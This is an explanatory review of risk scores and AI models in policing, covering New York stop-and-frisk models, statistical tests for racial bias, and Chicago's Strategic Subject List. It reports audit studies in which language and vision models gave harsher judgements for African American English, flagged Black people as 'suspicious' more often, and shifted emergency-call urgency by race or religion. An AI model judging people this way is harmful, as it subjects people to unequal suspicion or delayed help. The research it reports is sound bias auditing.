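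Goel and colleagues next ranked the stops by their estimated chance of finding a weapon. The top 6% contained half of the weapons found. Officers found a weapon in about one in four of those stops, compared with about one in 60 of the rest. Police could have found 90% of the weapons with only 58% of the stops, making about 121,000 fewer. Making only the highest-ranked stops would also have reduced the racial imbalance. Black people made up 61% of all those stopped for weapons but 44% of those in the top-ranked tenth of stops.

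This is the strongest evidence for replacing officers' judgement with a score. It comes from hundreds of thousands of real stops with known results and shows both a large gain in accuracy and a smaller burden on Black residents.

Officers also improved without a score once they made fewer stops. After court rulings against the practice and the election of a mayor who opposed it, weapon stops fell from 33,683 in the last four months of 2012 to 3,985 in the same months of 2013, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that the 3,985 stops their model ranked highest would have had a hit rate of 17%. Officers had therefore achieved more than half of the possible improvement, from 3% to 17%, by being more selective.

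A much simpler score performed almost as well as the full model. An officer would add three points for a suspicious object, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity and one for a suspicious bulge, then stop the person if the total reached the threshold for that area. This rule would have recovered half of the weapons with 8% of the stops. Unlike the full model, it does not use race. It also leaves out the vague reason "furtive movements". In the main lawsuit over the practice, an analysis of stop forms counted a stop as justified if the officer gave both that reason and "high crime area". The judge thought the analysis undercounted unjustified stops.

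Both versions depend on what officers notice and write down. An officer decides whether an object looks suspicious and fills in the form after the stop. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that officers follow "scripts of suspicion" when they do this. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* warns that some recorded reasons may be proxies for discrimination. If officers knew that a suspicious object was worth three points, some might report one more often. The New York study shows that a formula can combine officers' observations better than the officers did, but it did not test software that selects people without those observations.

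Police may also have reasons for a stop besides finding a weapon, such as deterring people from carrying one. Goel and colleagues answer that the officers' stated reason was suspicion of a weapon, and that a useful stop can still be illegal. The deterrence argument also needs its own evidence. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues found in a cost-benefit analysis (*Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*) that stops in Nashville and New York failed to achieve their stated public-safety goals.

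### Officers' skill varies by place and task

*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) examined more than 8 million stops in 16 US cities from 2019 to 2023. If officers can tell stronger suspicions from weaker ones, their hit rate should rise as they frisk fewer people, because they would first skip the frisks with the weakest grounds. If they chose people at random, the hit rate would stay the same.

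Frisks fell substantially over the period, and the hit rate for guns rose in almost every city, although no city's rate exceeded 10% of pedestrian frisks. Hit rates for other contraband, mostly drugs, changed little. This may reflect the law more than a lack of skill, because officers can legally frisk someone only if they suspect that the person is armed. The study did not establish that fewer frisks caused the rise in the hit rate for guns.

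Officers may be worse at choosing which drivers to search. Abrams and Goonetilleke cite a study of the Texas Highway Patrol in which troopers who searched often had about the same hit rate as those who searched rarely. They point out that an officer on a regular beat may know the people there, while a highway officer may have only seconds to observe a stranger. A score based on travel patterns may therefore have less accurate judgement to beat than a score compared with an experienced officer on foot.

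The share of frisks that found any contraband also varied by city, from less than 20% to roughly 75%, so a score that outperformed officers in one city could do worse than officers in another.

### Testing stop records for bias

Researchers disagree about bias even when they study the same records. Goel and colleagues list earlier studies of New York's stops. One found that police stopped minorities more often than local crime rates would explain, while another found no evidence of racial bias. The studies used different tests, which can fail for different reasons.

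A benchmark test compares how often police stop or search different groups. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 80% of those stopped in New York but about half of the population. The test's weakness is the choice of comparison, because residents differ in how much time they spend outdoors, where they go and what they do there. For traffic stops, some researchers have used drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes as a sample of people on the road.

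Adjusting for more facts can also hide unfair treatment. If officers apply a lower standard in mainly minority neighbourhoods, a comparison within each neighbourhood will not show it. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls this included-variable bias and warns that controlling for everything on New York's stop forms may understate unjustified disparities.

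The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers seem to be searching its members on weaker evidence. The test can mislead because it uses the average success rate, while bias depends on the weakest evidence on which officers will search. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, searches of White drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The test suggests bias against Black drivers, even though officers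 applied the same threshold to everyone.

The outcome test can also miss bias. Suppose White drivers have either an 8% or a 20% chance of carrying contraband, and equal numbers of Black drivers have an 8% and a 50% chance. Officers search White drivers whose chance is above 15% and Black drivers whose chance is above 5%. They find contraband on 20% of the White drivers they search and 29% of the Black drivers. Because the rate is lower for White drivers, the test would suggest bias against them, even though officers searched Black drivers with an 8% chance and did not search White drivers with the same chance.

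Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the officers' standard for searching directly. They assume that an officer judges each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches when that chance exceeds a threshold. They then fit a statistical model to find thresholds and risk distributions that would produce the recorded search and hit rates. Many combinations would fit a single department, so they assume that differences between races and between departments combine in a regular way. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this leaves 606 unknown quantities to estimate from 800 observed rates.

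They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for White and Black drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of White drivers (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold for Black drivers was lower (6% against 9%). As in the second example above, a small group of Black drivers with a high chance of carrying contraband seems to have raised their average hit rate.

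Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, note that the threshold test's results depend on the exact form of the model and that the data alone cannot determine the thresholds. They propose reporting bias only when the benchmark and outcome tests agree, meaning that police search a group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. Data on loans, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions approximately met this condition.

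The combined test can still fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. The higher search rate and lower hit rate both suggest bias against the first group, but officers actually apply a lower threshold to the second. The researchers suggest this could happen if innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination act nervously around police, which makes them harder to tell apart from the guilty.

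### Findings from traffic stops

The Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project* is the largest collection of these records, with more than 200 million traffic stops. Stanford University hosts the data. The project's researchers analysed about 95 million of the stops, made by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments between 2011 and 2018.

Researchers tested whether race influenced officers' decisions to stop cars by comparing stops at the same time of evening in different seasons, when it was sometimes light and sometimes dark. A driver's race is harder to see after dark. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped in darkness, which suggests that race influenced some daytime stops. Street lighting could make the test understate bias, and seasonal changes in who drives and how they drive could distort the result in either direction.

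The researchers also examined searches in the places with enough data. In six cities, police searched 9.5% of stopped Black drivers, 7.2% of Hispanic drivers and 3.9% of White drivers. They found contraband in 13.9%, 11.0% and 18.2% of those searches, respectively. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when they saw at least a 5.0% chance of finding contraband, compared with 4.6% for Hispanic drivers and 10.0% for White drivers. In eight state patrols, the estimated thresholds were 16.0% for Black drivers, 13.9% for Hispanic drivers and 20.9% for White drivers. All three measures suggest bias, although officers might search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, which could also lower the estimated thresholds.

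The same study shows that searches can fall substantially without a score. After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana, police there searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have no contraband, but they still applied a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers than White drivers.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Gaebler and Goel applied their combined test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022. The test indicated bias against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. The outcome test alone would have indicated bias against White people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

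Auditors could run the same tests on a score without having to estimate the threshold, because the agency sets it. But Gaebler and Goel point out that applying a single threshold to miscalibrated estimates amounts to a double standard. If scores are twice the true risk for one group and accurate for another, a 10% threshold flags people in the first group at a real risk of 5% and people in the second at 10%. That gap would resemble the one between officers' estimated thresholds for Black and White drivers in the six cities.

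### People whom officers never stopped

Nobody knows whether the people officers let pass were carrying weapons, so Goel and colleagues set two conditions for using their model. An officer must already have been ready to make the stop under the usual practice, and the estimated chance of finding a weapon must exceed the threshold. They call the first condition critical because the model was trained only on stops that took place and might not work for the population at large. Under these conditions, the score can be used only to rule out stops that officers would otherwise have made.

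Suppose officers stop people with a bulge under their jacket only if they also seem nervous, and 20% of those stopped have a weapon. If the records mention the bulge but not the nervousness, a model trained on them will estimate a 20% chance of a weapon for anyone with a bulge. That estimate is accurate for the recorded stops. But most people on the street with a bulge have only a phone or a wallet, and perhaps one in a thousand is armed. A camera system using the model would still assign each of them a 20% chance. The New York result therefore offers little support for systems that search for suspects among all passing drivers.

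Stop records can also hide officers' bias because they leave out people who were not stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) prove in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if race affects whom police stop, comparing what happens to people after a stop gives biased estimates of discrimination unless researchers have additional data or make strong assumptions that they cannot test. Adding control variables often does not solve the problem.

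Suppose officers see 500 White people and 500 members of a minority, and in each group 100 people show strong signs of a threat and 400 show weak signs. The officers stop everyone with strong signs, but they stop people with weak signs only if they belong to the minority. Among those with strong signs, they use force against 20 White people and 30 minority members. They also use force against 20 of the 400 minority members with weak signs. In the stop records, officers use force in 20 of 100 stops of White people (20%) and 50 of 500 stops of minority members (10%). Judged by these rates, officers seem to treat the minority more gently, even though the two groups behave identically and officers use force against more than twice as many minority members.

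Knox and colleagues applied their correction to New York's records from 2003 to 2013. Assuming no bias in who was stopped, they would have estimated that police handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that they classified as discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

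These corrected figures depend on the share of stops of minority members that police would not have made if the person had been White. Knox and colleagues put that share at 32% for Black people and 35% for Hispanic people, and a later *Corrigendum* addresses the values used in one of their article's tables. They based their assumptions partly on the weapon-stop study by Goel and colleagues, and they show how hit rates can be used to calculate a minimum for the share. In that study, stops of Black people succeeded 2.5% of the time, and stops of White people in similar circumstances would have succeeded 3.8% of the time. If the stops of Black people that police would have made regardless of race also succeeded 3.8% of the time, they can make up at most about two-thirds of all stops of Black people, so at least a third would not have happened if the person had been White.

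The same kind of selection affects tests based on hit rates. In New York's pedestrian data, White people whom police stopped were more likely to be carrying contraband than other people they stopped. Gaebler and Goel think discrimination in the stops themselves is a likely reason. They limited their California test to searches because researchers can count the people officers stopped but cannot easily define everyone officers might have stopped.

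Researchers are now trying to fill that gap. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using data on where people travel, and combines these data with tests of how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) narrows the missing population to people whom police might have stopped, because an officer who passes someone on the pavement would usually not stop them whatever their race. Neither approach can show what an unstopped person was carrying, which is needed to check a score.

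Many stops also begin with someone other than the officer. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) attributes 21,130 of 34,009 New York stops from 2018 to 2020 (62%) to emergency calls. Their hit rate partly reflects the caller's judgement. A fair comparison of officers' judgement with a score would separate these stops from those that officers began on their own suspicion.

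### Arrests as a measure of offending

Goel and colleagues counted weapons instead of arrests because officers have less discretion over whether they find a weapon than over whether they arrest someone. They found that police did not arrest everyone who had a weapon. An arrest can also be unrelated to the reason for the stop. A higher arrest rate among the White people police stop could mean that police require stronger evidence to stop them, or that police are quicker to arrest them.

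Many scores can't be checked against anything like a count of weapons found. One example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, it is about 65% accurate, roughly the same as people with no expertise in criminal justice. That comparison measures reoffending by rearrest, so a prediction can count as correct because police were watching one group more closely.

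This can give a score an undeserved advantage over an officer. In the earlier example of biased training labels, an officer who correctly judged both groups equally likely to offend would seem to underestimate group A's risk, while a model that rated A's members twice as risky would match the records. Scores that predict smuggling partly avoid this problem, because officers either find contraband or do not.

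## Controlled tests of AI models asked to judge who is suspicious

Software can judge suspicion without being trained on arrest records. An officer can give a general-purpose AI model a video or a case file and ask whether the person in it looks suspicious. Researchers test such models by changing one detail, such as the person's dialect or skin tone, and checking whether the answer changes. Some models' answers change with race, religion or dialect, but the changes differ greatly between models and questions. In one 2026 test, describing a suspect as Black sometimes made models treat an emergency call as less urgent.

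### How these models differ from a trained risk score

A language model learns to predict the next word in general text, whereas a conventional risk score learns to predict a label for crime. Given the words "This person seems", the language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "suspicious". Those probabilities depend on how people write about one another, including the stereotypes they use. Vision-language models also learn associations between words and images. Developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes openly offensive answers rarer but may leave the learned associations in place.

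Controlled tests give the model two versions of the same case, so an auditor doesn't need a label showing who actually offended. If only the person's skin tone differs, the answers should match, whether or not the person is guilty. Researchers also see the model's answer for everyone in the test, including people an officer would have ignored, which avoids the main gap in stop records.

### Dialect and criminal judgements

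An early test of this kind varied only how a person wrote. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now superseded. They adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

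The researchers then gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder. The models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. A tweet is not evidence of a crime, so only the differences between the dialects are informative. The rates also include a second set of tweets, whose content differed between the dialects, but Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both sets.

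The models gave very different answers when a prompt named the group. GPT-4's top words for African Americans included "passionate" and "intelligent", while its top words for texts in African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the researchers found that training on human feedback had improved the model's associations with African Americans when they were named, but had not clearly changed its associations with the dialect. An audit that only asked models about racial groups would therefore have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

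That pattern may not hold for other dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in nearly all the models tested, but there was more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it used the dialect. This may be because developers worked harder to suppress statements about race in America than about regional German speech, though the study did not test that explanation. Bias can also depend on whether a model judges people separately or together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets separately and then in pairs, and found stronger bias in pairs. A police tool that asked a model to compare several people in one prompt could have the same problem.

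### Home-security videos

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used real footage to test GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are also now superseded. They chose 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring cameras had shared publicly in 2019 in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas. Each video showed one person near a home. The researchers gave the models still frames and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times.

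Human annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time, and GPT-4 did so in 20% of the cases it answered. When annotators saw no crime, Gemini still recommended calling the police in 38.5% of its answers, Claude in 43.0% and GPT-4 in 11.9%. GPT-4 refused about four-fifths of the police questions, so its figures for calling the police come from an unusual subset. The models' answers also often differed, with Claude and GPT-4 giving different types of answer about the police for 76.8% of the videos on which they could be compared.

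The evidence on neighbourhoods is weaker. Jain and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for the activity shown, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and the area's income, house prices and other characteristics. They estimated that GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in a neighbourhood that was 75% White than in one that was 25% White, and Gemini about 8 points less likely. The prompts gave no location, so the models may have responded to something visible in the frames.

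But the researchers did not vary the neighbourhood while holding the rest of the scene fixed, and simpler comparisons gave mixed results. When no crime was visible, each model recommended calling the police about equally often in mostly White and mostly minority areas. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended it more often in mostly White areas (64.7% against 51.8%). They found no sign that the models recommended calling the police more often on people with darker skin.

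### Emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models assigned each emergency call one of five urgency levels. Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man or gave no race. Each model classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications across all models.

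The extra detail made almost no difference when a caller described violence in progress. The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels. It was 0.207 levels in more ambiguous cases, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, where a police officer would also have the most discretion.

Mentioning a man's race or including signs of his religion raised the urgency the models assigned in some scenarios and lowered it in others. When a man left a backpack at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the urgency by an average of 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack loitered near a monument, similar signs lowered it by 0.233, mainly because of a few models such as Claude, which lowered it by 1.667. Describing a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar as Black raised the urgency by 0.116 levels, but when a caller reported that a man had followed her home, the same description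 lowered it by 0.220.

Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have dampened the models' responses to explicit mentions of Black suspects. A lower rating can still do harm, because the caller who reports being followed might wait longer for help. The test compared "a Black man" with no racial description, but not with "a White man", so some of the change in ratings may come from giving any description at all.

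Models also appear to react to explicit combinations of race and crime. In a preliminary experiment in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), an image model refused 79.3% of requests that combined a Black identity with a criminal appearance and 17.3% of those that combined it with an innocent one. Such refusals might prevent some offensive outputs, but less obvious cues, such as dialect, could still affect a model's answers.

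### Faces and surveillance video

A model can also be unsafe because it judges everyone by appearance. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight vision-language models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether the person looked suspicious, posed a security threat or looked like a criminal. These questions cannot be answered from a face, so the correct response was almost always "cannot tell". GPT-5.2 answered 86.4% of the legal and security questions correctly, compared with 7.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision.

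Across the models, the average racial gap in harmful answers to those questions was 2.1 percentage points. Even a small gap can matter when flags are rare. In the healthcare part of the test, one model gave harmful answers for 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people. A camera system with those rates would flag 1,000 Asian people and 9,000 Black people if it scanned a million from each group. However, the photographs showed different people, so lighting or expression could explain some of the differences. Khazaie and colleagues also did not test whether the gaps were statistically significant.

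*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) used more tightly controlled images to test SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of an image that best matches a typed phrase. In one set of synthetic images, four people differed only in race, and nothing suggested that any of them had committed a crime. The model selected the Black person 33 percentage points more often for "the suspicious person" than for "the person". Across a range of crime words, it selected the Black person 9.2 points more often than for occupations. In real photographs, the gap was 2.6 points.

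Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to the parts of SteerViT that connect text to images. The captions used to train SteerViT to match phrases to images did not contain the words "criminal" or "thief", and its separate text component did not link crime words to Black people. A developer who checked only the captions for crime stereotypes would therefore have missed the effect. SteerViT cannot indicate that nobody fits a phrase, because the shares it assigns to different parts of an image always add up to 100%. Four other models showed no comparable effect for crime words, so the result does not apply to vision models in general.

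Models that analyse video must also recognise what someone is doing. For *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026), Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert created 8,400 simulated clips in which they could change a person's skin tone while keeping the movement, clothing and scene the same. In one example, a model correctly labelled a light-skinned person's cartwheel but labelled the same movement by a dark-skinned person as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. A system that detects fights could make a similar error and flag harmless movement as suspicious.

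Models also make many errors that have no known connection to race. Princeton Engineering describes a test of 12 models on clips from 185 hours of real police footage. Students had noted whether officers in the footage ran, drew a weapon, handcuffed someone or gave medical help. The best models correctly identified what was happening in about 77% of one-minute clips, and the worst in 11%.

### Hiding race from a model

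If a model reacts to race, an agency might try to remove race from the material the model receives. A California law already requires something similar for prosecutors, who must make a first decision about charges from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well this redaction works. They developed bc2, an AI tool that prosecutors used to redact reports in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The tool also removes locations and more physical details than the law requires.

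The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. To test whether race could still be inferred after redaction, they used 1,445 reports with one arrested person whose race was on record. An AI model rated possible clues to race in each report, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and ways of speaking. A statistical model then used those ratings to estimate whether the person was non-White. To simulate redaction, the researchers left out the ratings for the kinds of clue that a redactor would remove.

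The table shows how often the statistical model correctly ranked two reports from the same county, one about a White person and one about a non-White person. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| After the redactions California requires | 70.2% |
| After bc2's additional redactions | 62.7% |
| Only county demographics, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 52.9% |

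The required redactions left some information about race above the bottom row's baseline, and removing locations and further physical details eliminated 43.1% of it. These results assume perfect redaction, but in a separate sample, bc2 missed at least one legally required redaction in 3.3% of reports.

Deleting names and racial labels from a case file would therefore leave a police model with many proxies for race. Some are hard to remove without damaging the evidence. Walia and colleagues argue that a victim's words in African American English should usually stay as they are, because prosecutors need the facts unaltered, but the dialect experiments showed that such wording alone could change a model's judgement. A model that can infer race may not use it, so an agency would still need to test the redacted files with paired versions.

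Hiding people's appearance in video to protect them from bias could lead to more false alarms about them. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on videos of fights and ordinary scenes. Blurring faces reduced the accuracy of all four and raised their false positive rates by 2 to 10.5 percentage points, with the largest rise from 20.5% to 31%.

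### From a laboratory test to a police product

A police product adds its own instructions, data and threshold to a model, and any of these can change the result. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to find unusual behaviour in short surveillance clips. With one prompt, it caught 4.5% of the clips that contained such behaviour, and all of its flags were correct. With the same model and clips, adding a list of the kinds of behaviour to look for raised the share caught to 53.3%, but 19% of the flags were then wrong.

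Developers may also change a model's tendencies on purpose. In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) found that models often interpreted crimes in surveillance footage as normal events. They added steps that pushed the model towards criminal explanations, which improved detection. A test of the original model would not show how the modified one treats different groups.

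The data given to a model can introduce bias that a test of the model alone would miss. If a product such as Flock's OS Investigate supplies a model with arrest records, the model could reproduce the bias in those records even if it treats identical files equally. Officers also decide what to ask, whether to rephrase a question after a refusal and which answers to act on. A laboratory result therefore cannot establish whether a product is biased or safe.

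An agency could learn more by running paired case files through the complete product, using the vendor's prompts and threshold and the kinds of questions the agency's officers ask. Guey and colleagues have published their scenarios and code so that agencies can test models before adopting them. Agencies also need to retest regularly, because vendors replace models quickly. GPT-5.2, among the newest models in these studies, is no longer OpenAI's latest.

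## Audits and trials of scoring systems that police have used

Auditors of a working system can test whether the score predicted accurately, whether it treated groups differently, and whether acting on it reduced crime. The results can differ, because a score may identify people in real danger while the police response does nothing to protect them. Chicago has the fullest record on all three. Its police scored several hundred thousand people with no measurable reduction in shootings, and economists later used the department's records to build a much more accurate model for a different purpose.

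### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of a risk model for the Chicago police, the first five under the name Strategic Subject List. The pilot version, which went to district commanders in March 2013, used records of people arrested together to estimate each person's risk of being murdered. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the calculation. If police had arrested two people together and one later died in a homicide, the other had a first-degree link to a victim. Anyone arrested with that survivor had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and used no other information. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. The designers distrusted figures that high and capped them at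 "500+".

The plan was to give each of the city's 22 police districts the names of its 20 highest scorers and of everyone who scored 500 or higher. Headquarters staff first checked the ranking against police intelligence, and the final list had 426 names.

The police would not choose at random which high scorers to list, so Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had to find a comparison group afterwards. This was possible because the list had left out many people with similar scores. Some districts had few high scorers and listed people with lower scores, while headquarters removed some high scorers elsewhere. Their comparison group was 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. The researchers gave the most weight to those who best matched the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact.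 Listed people still had higher risk scores on average (269 against 209), and the researchers adjusted for that.

Over the following year, listed people were neither more nor less likely than a matched comparison group to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and the published margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7 times.

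The list might have provoked shootings, or it might have changed whom police arrested for them. Chicago police told the researchers that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues find the second explanation more plausible, partly because listed people were no more likely to be victims and because the additional police contact did not account for the arrests. They could not confirm it because the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Unmeasured differences between the groups could also have contributed.

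If the police explanation is right, police were drawing murder and shooting suspects from a model's list of likely murder victims. This would also have distorted later tests of the model's accuracy. If an evaluator counted shooting arrests as correct predictions, arrests that resulted from using the list would have made it look more accurate, even if the people on it had fired no more shots than anyone else.

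The pilot barely tested prevention, because commanders received names but almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. Commanders in 10 districts told officers to make contact with listed people if they noticed them, and commanders in seven sent officers to find them. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded street contact with police, so the pilot mainly brought them more police attention.

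Homicides in Chicago had begun to decline before the list existed. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after April 2013 than the earlier trend predicted. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if the programme had begun in each of several earlier months. Every false start date from October 2012 onwards also produced a statistically significant fall, the largest of them 6.3 homicides a month.

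The pilot identified people at unusually high risk, but it was a weak predictor of who would be killed. Three of the 426 people on its list died in homicides within a year, a rate of 0.7%, which was 233 times that of the average resident. But the city had 405 homicides in that period, so the list missed more than 99% of the victims. The model's designers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That outcome is much broader than murder, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the model improved.

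### From 426 names to 399,412

By July 2018, the program had expanded well beyond the pilot, and 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Police now scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before each calculation, including people with no history of violence. The model estimated each person's combined chance of being a victim or an offender in a shooting over the next 18 months.

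Version 5 used eight attributes:

- times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- age at the latest arrest
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- arrests for unauthorised use of a weapon
- arrests for violent incidents
- arrests for drug offences
- gang affiliation

Version 6, which replaced numerical scores with risk tiers in January 2019, dropped the last two. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, being the victim of a shooting or assault predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession. Yet victims whom police had never arrested received no score, because the department had no identification number for them, whereas someone arrested for a minor driving offence could be scored.

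The Chicago Police Department used the scores both to offer help and to punish. They informed home visits, which the department described as warning people about the consequences of crime and offering to connect them with social services. People who received a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The scores could also count towards a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports.

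The Chicago Office of Inspector General found the scores unreliable for operational use, although it did not test their statistical accuracy. Nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths, and others listed more weapons incidents over four years than over ten. The model counted arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Any officer could look up a score, whatever their duties. Department staff wrongly told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. The sheriff's office had access under a signed agreement, prosecutors received scores in some records, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score.

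Officers also misunderstood whom the model had scored. Police had confirmed 16.3% of the people in version 5 as gang members. One district commander estimated that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score belonged to a gang. The commander's estimate isn't directly comparable with the 16.3% because it includes associates, but both officers seem to have exaggerated a real feature of the group, as people do with stereotypes. The software had created this group, and the officers applied their belief to anyone who had been arrested.

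It remains unknown whether the score treated racial groups differently, because neither Saunders and colleagues nor the inspector general compared its accuracy across them. The people scored had the same demographic make-up as people arrested in Chicago. The ACLU of Illinois, which had long opposed the databases, describes those people as disproportionately people of colour. This shows who had a score, but not whether the scores overstated anyone's risk.

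The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal funding ended. It had spent $3.8 million in grants on the models and made no plan to sustain them.

### Predicting victims in order to help them

Police records could still contain useful information about shootings despite the pilot's failure. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the Chicago department's records of almost 644,000 people, using 1,411 features that covered each person's arrests, victimisations and associates. They tested it on 327,181 people over 18 months from April 2018, a period not included in the training data. These figures come from the paper's 2024 revision.

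| Group | Number shot within 18 months | Share of the group shot | Share of all the city's shooting victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people with the highest predicted risk | 83 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a prediction (327,181) | 2,827 | 0.9% | 66.6% |
| Chicago (2.7 million) | 4,244 | 0.2% | 100% |

The choice of training label mattered most. In the early 2010s, police made an arrest for fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than 10% of its non-fatal shootings, so shooting arrests could have been a biased label. Victims are much easier to count because nearly all seek medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot wounds to the police.

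The model predicted who would be shot, an outcome that police did not control, so a check of its calibration means far more than one against arrest records. Black people's average predicted risk was about 2.2 times that of other groups, and their actual rate of being shot closely matched the predictions. The model somewhat overestimated the risk to Hispanic people at the top of the ranking. Removing race from the features barely changed the results. The arrest histories may well have reflected biased policing, but the model had learned how those histories related to being shot.

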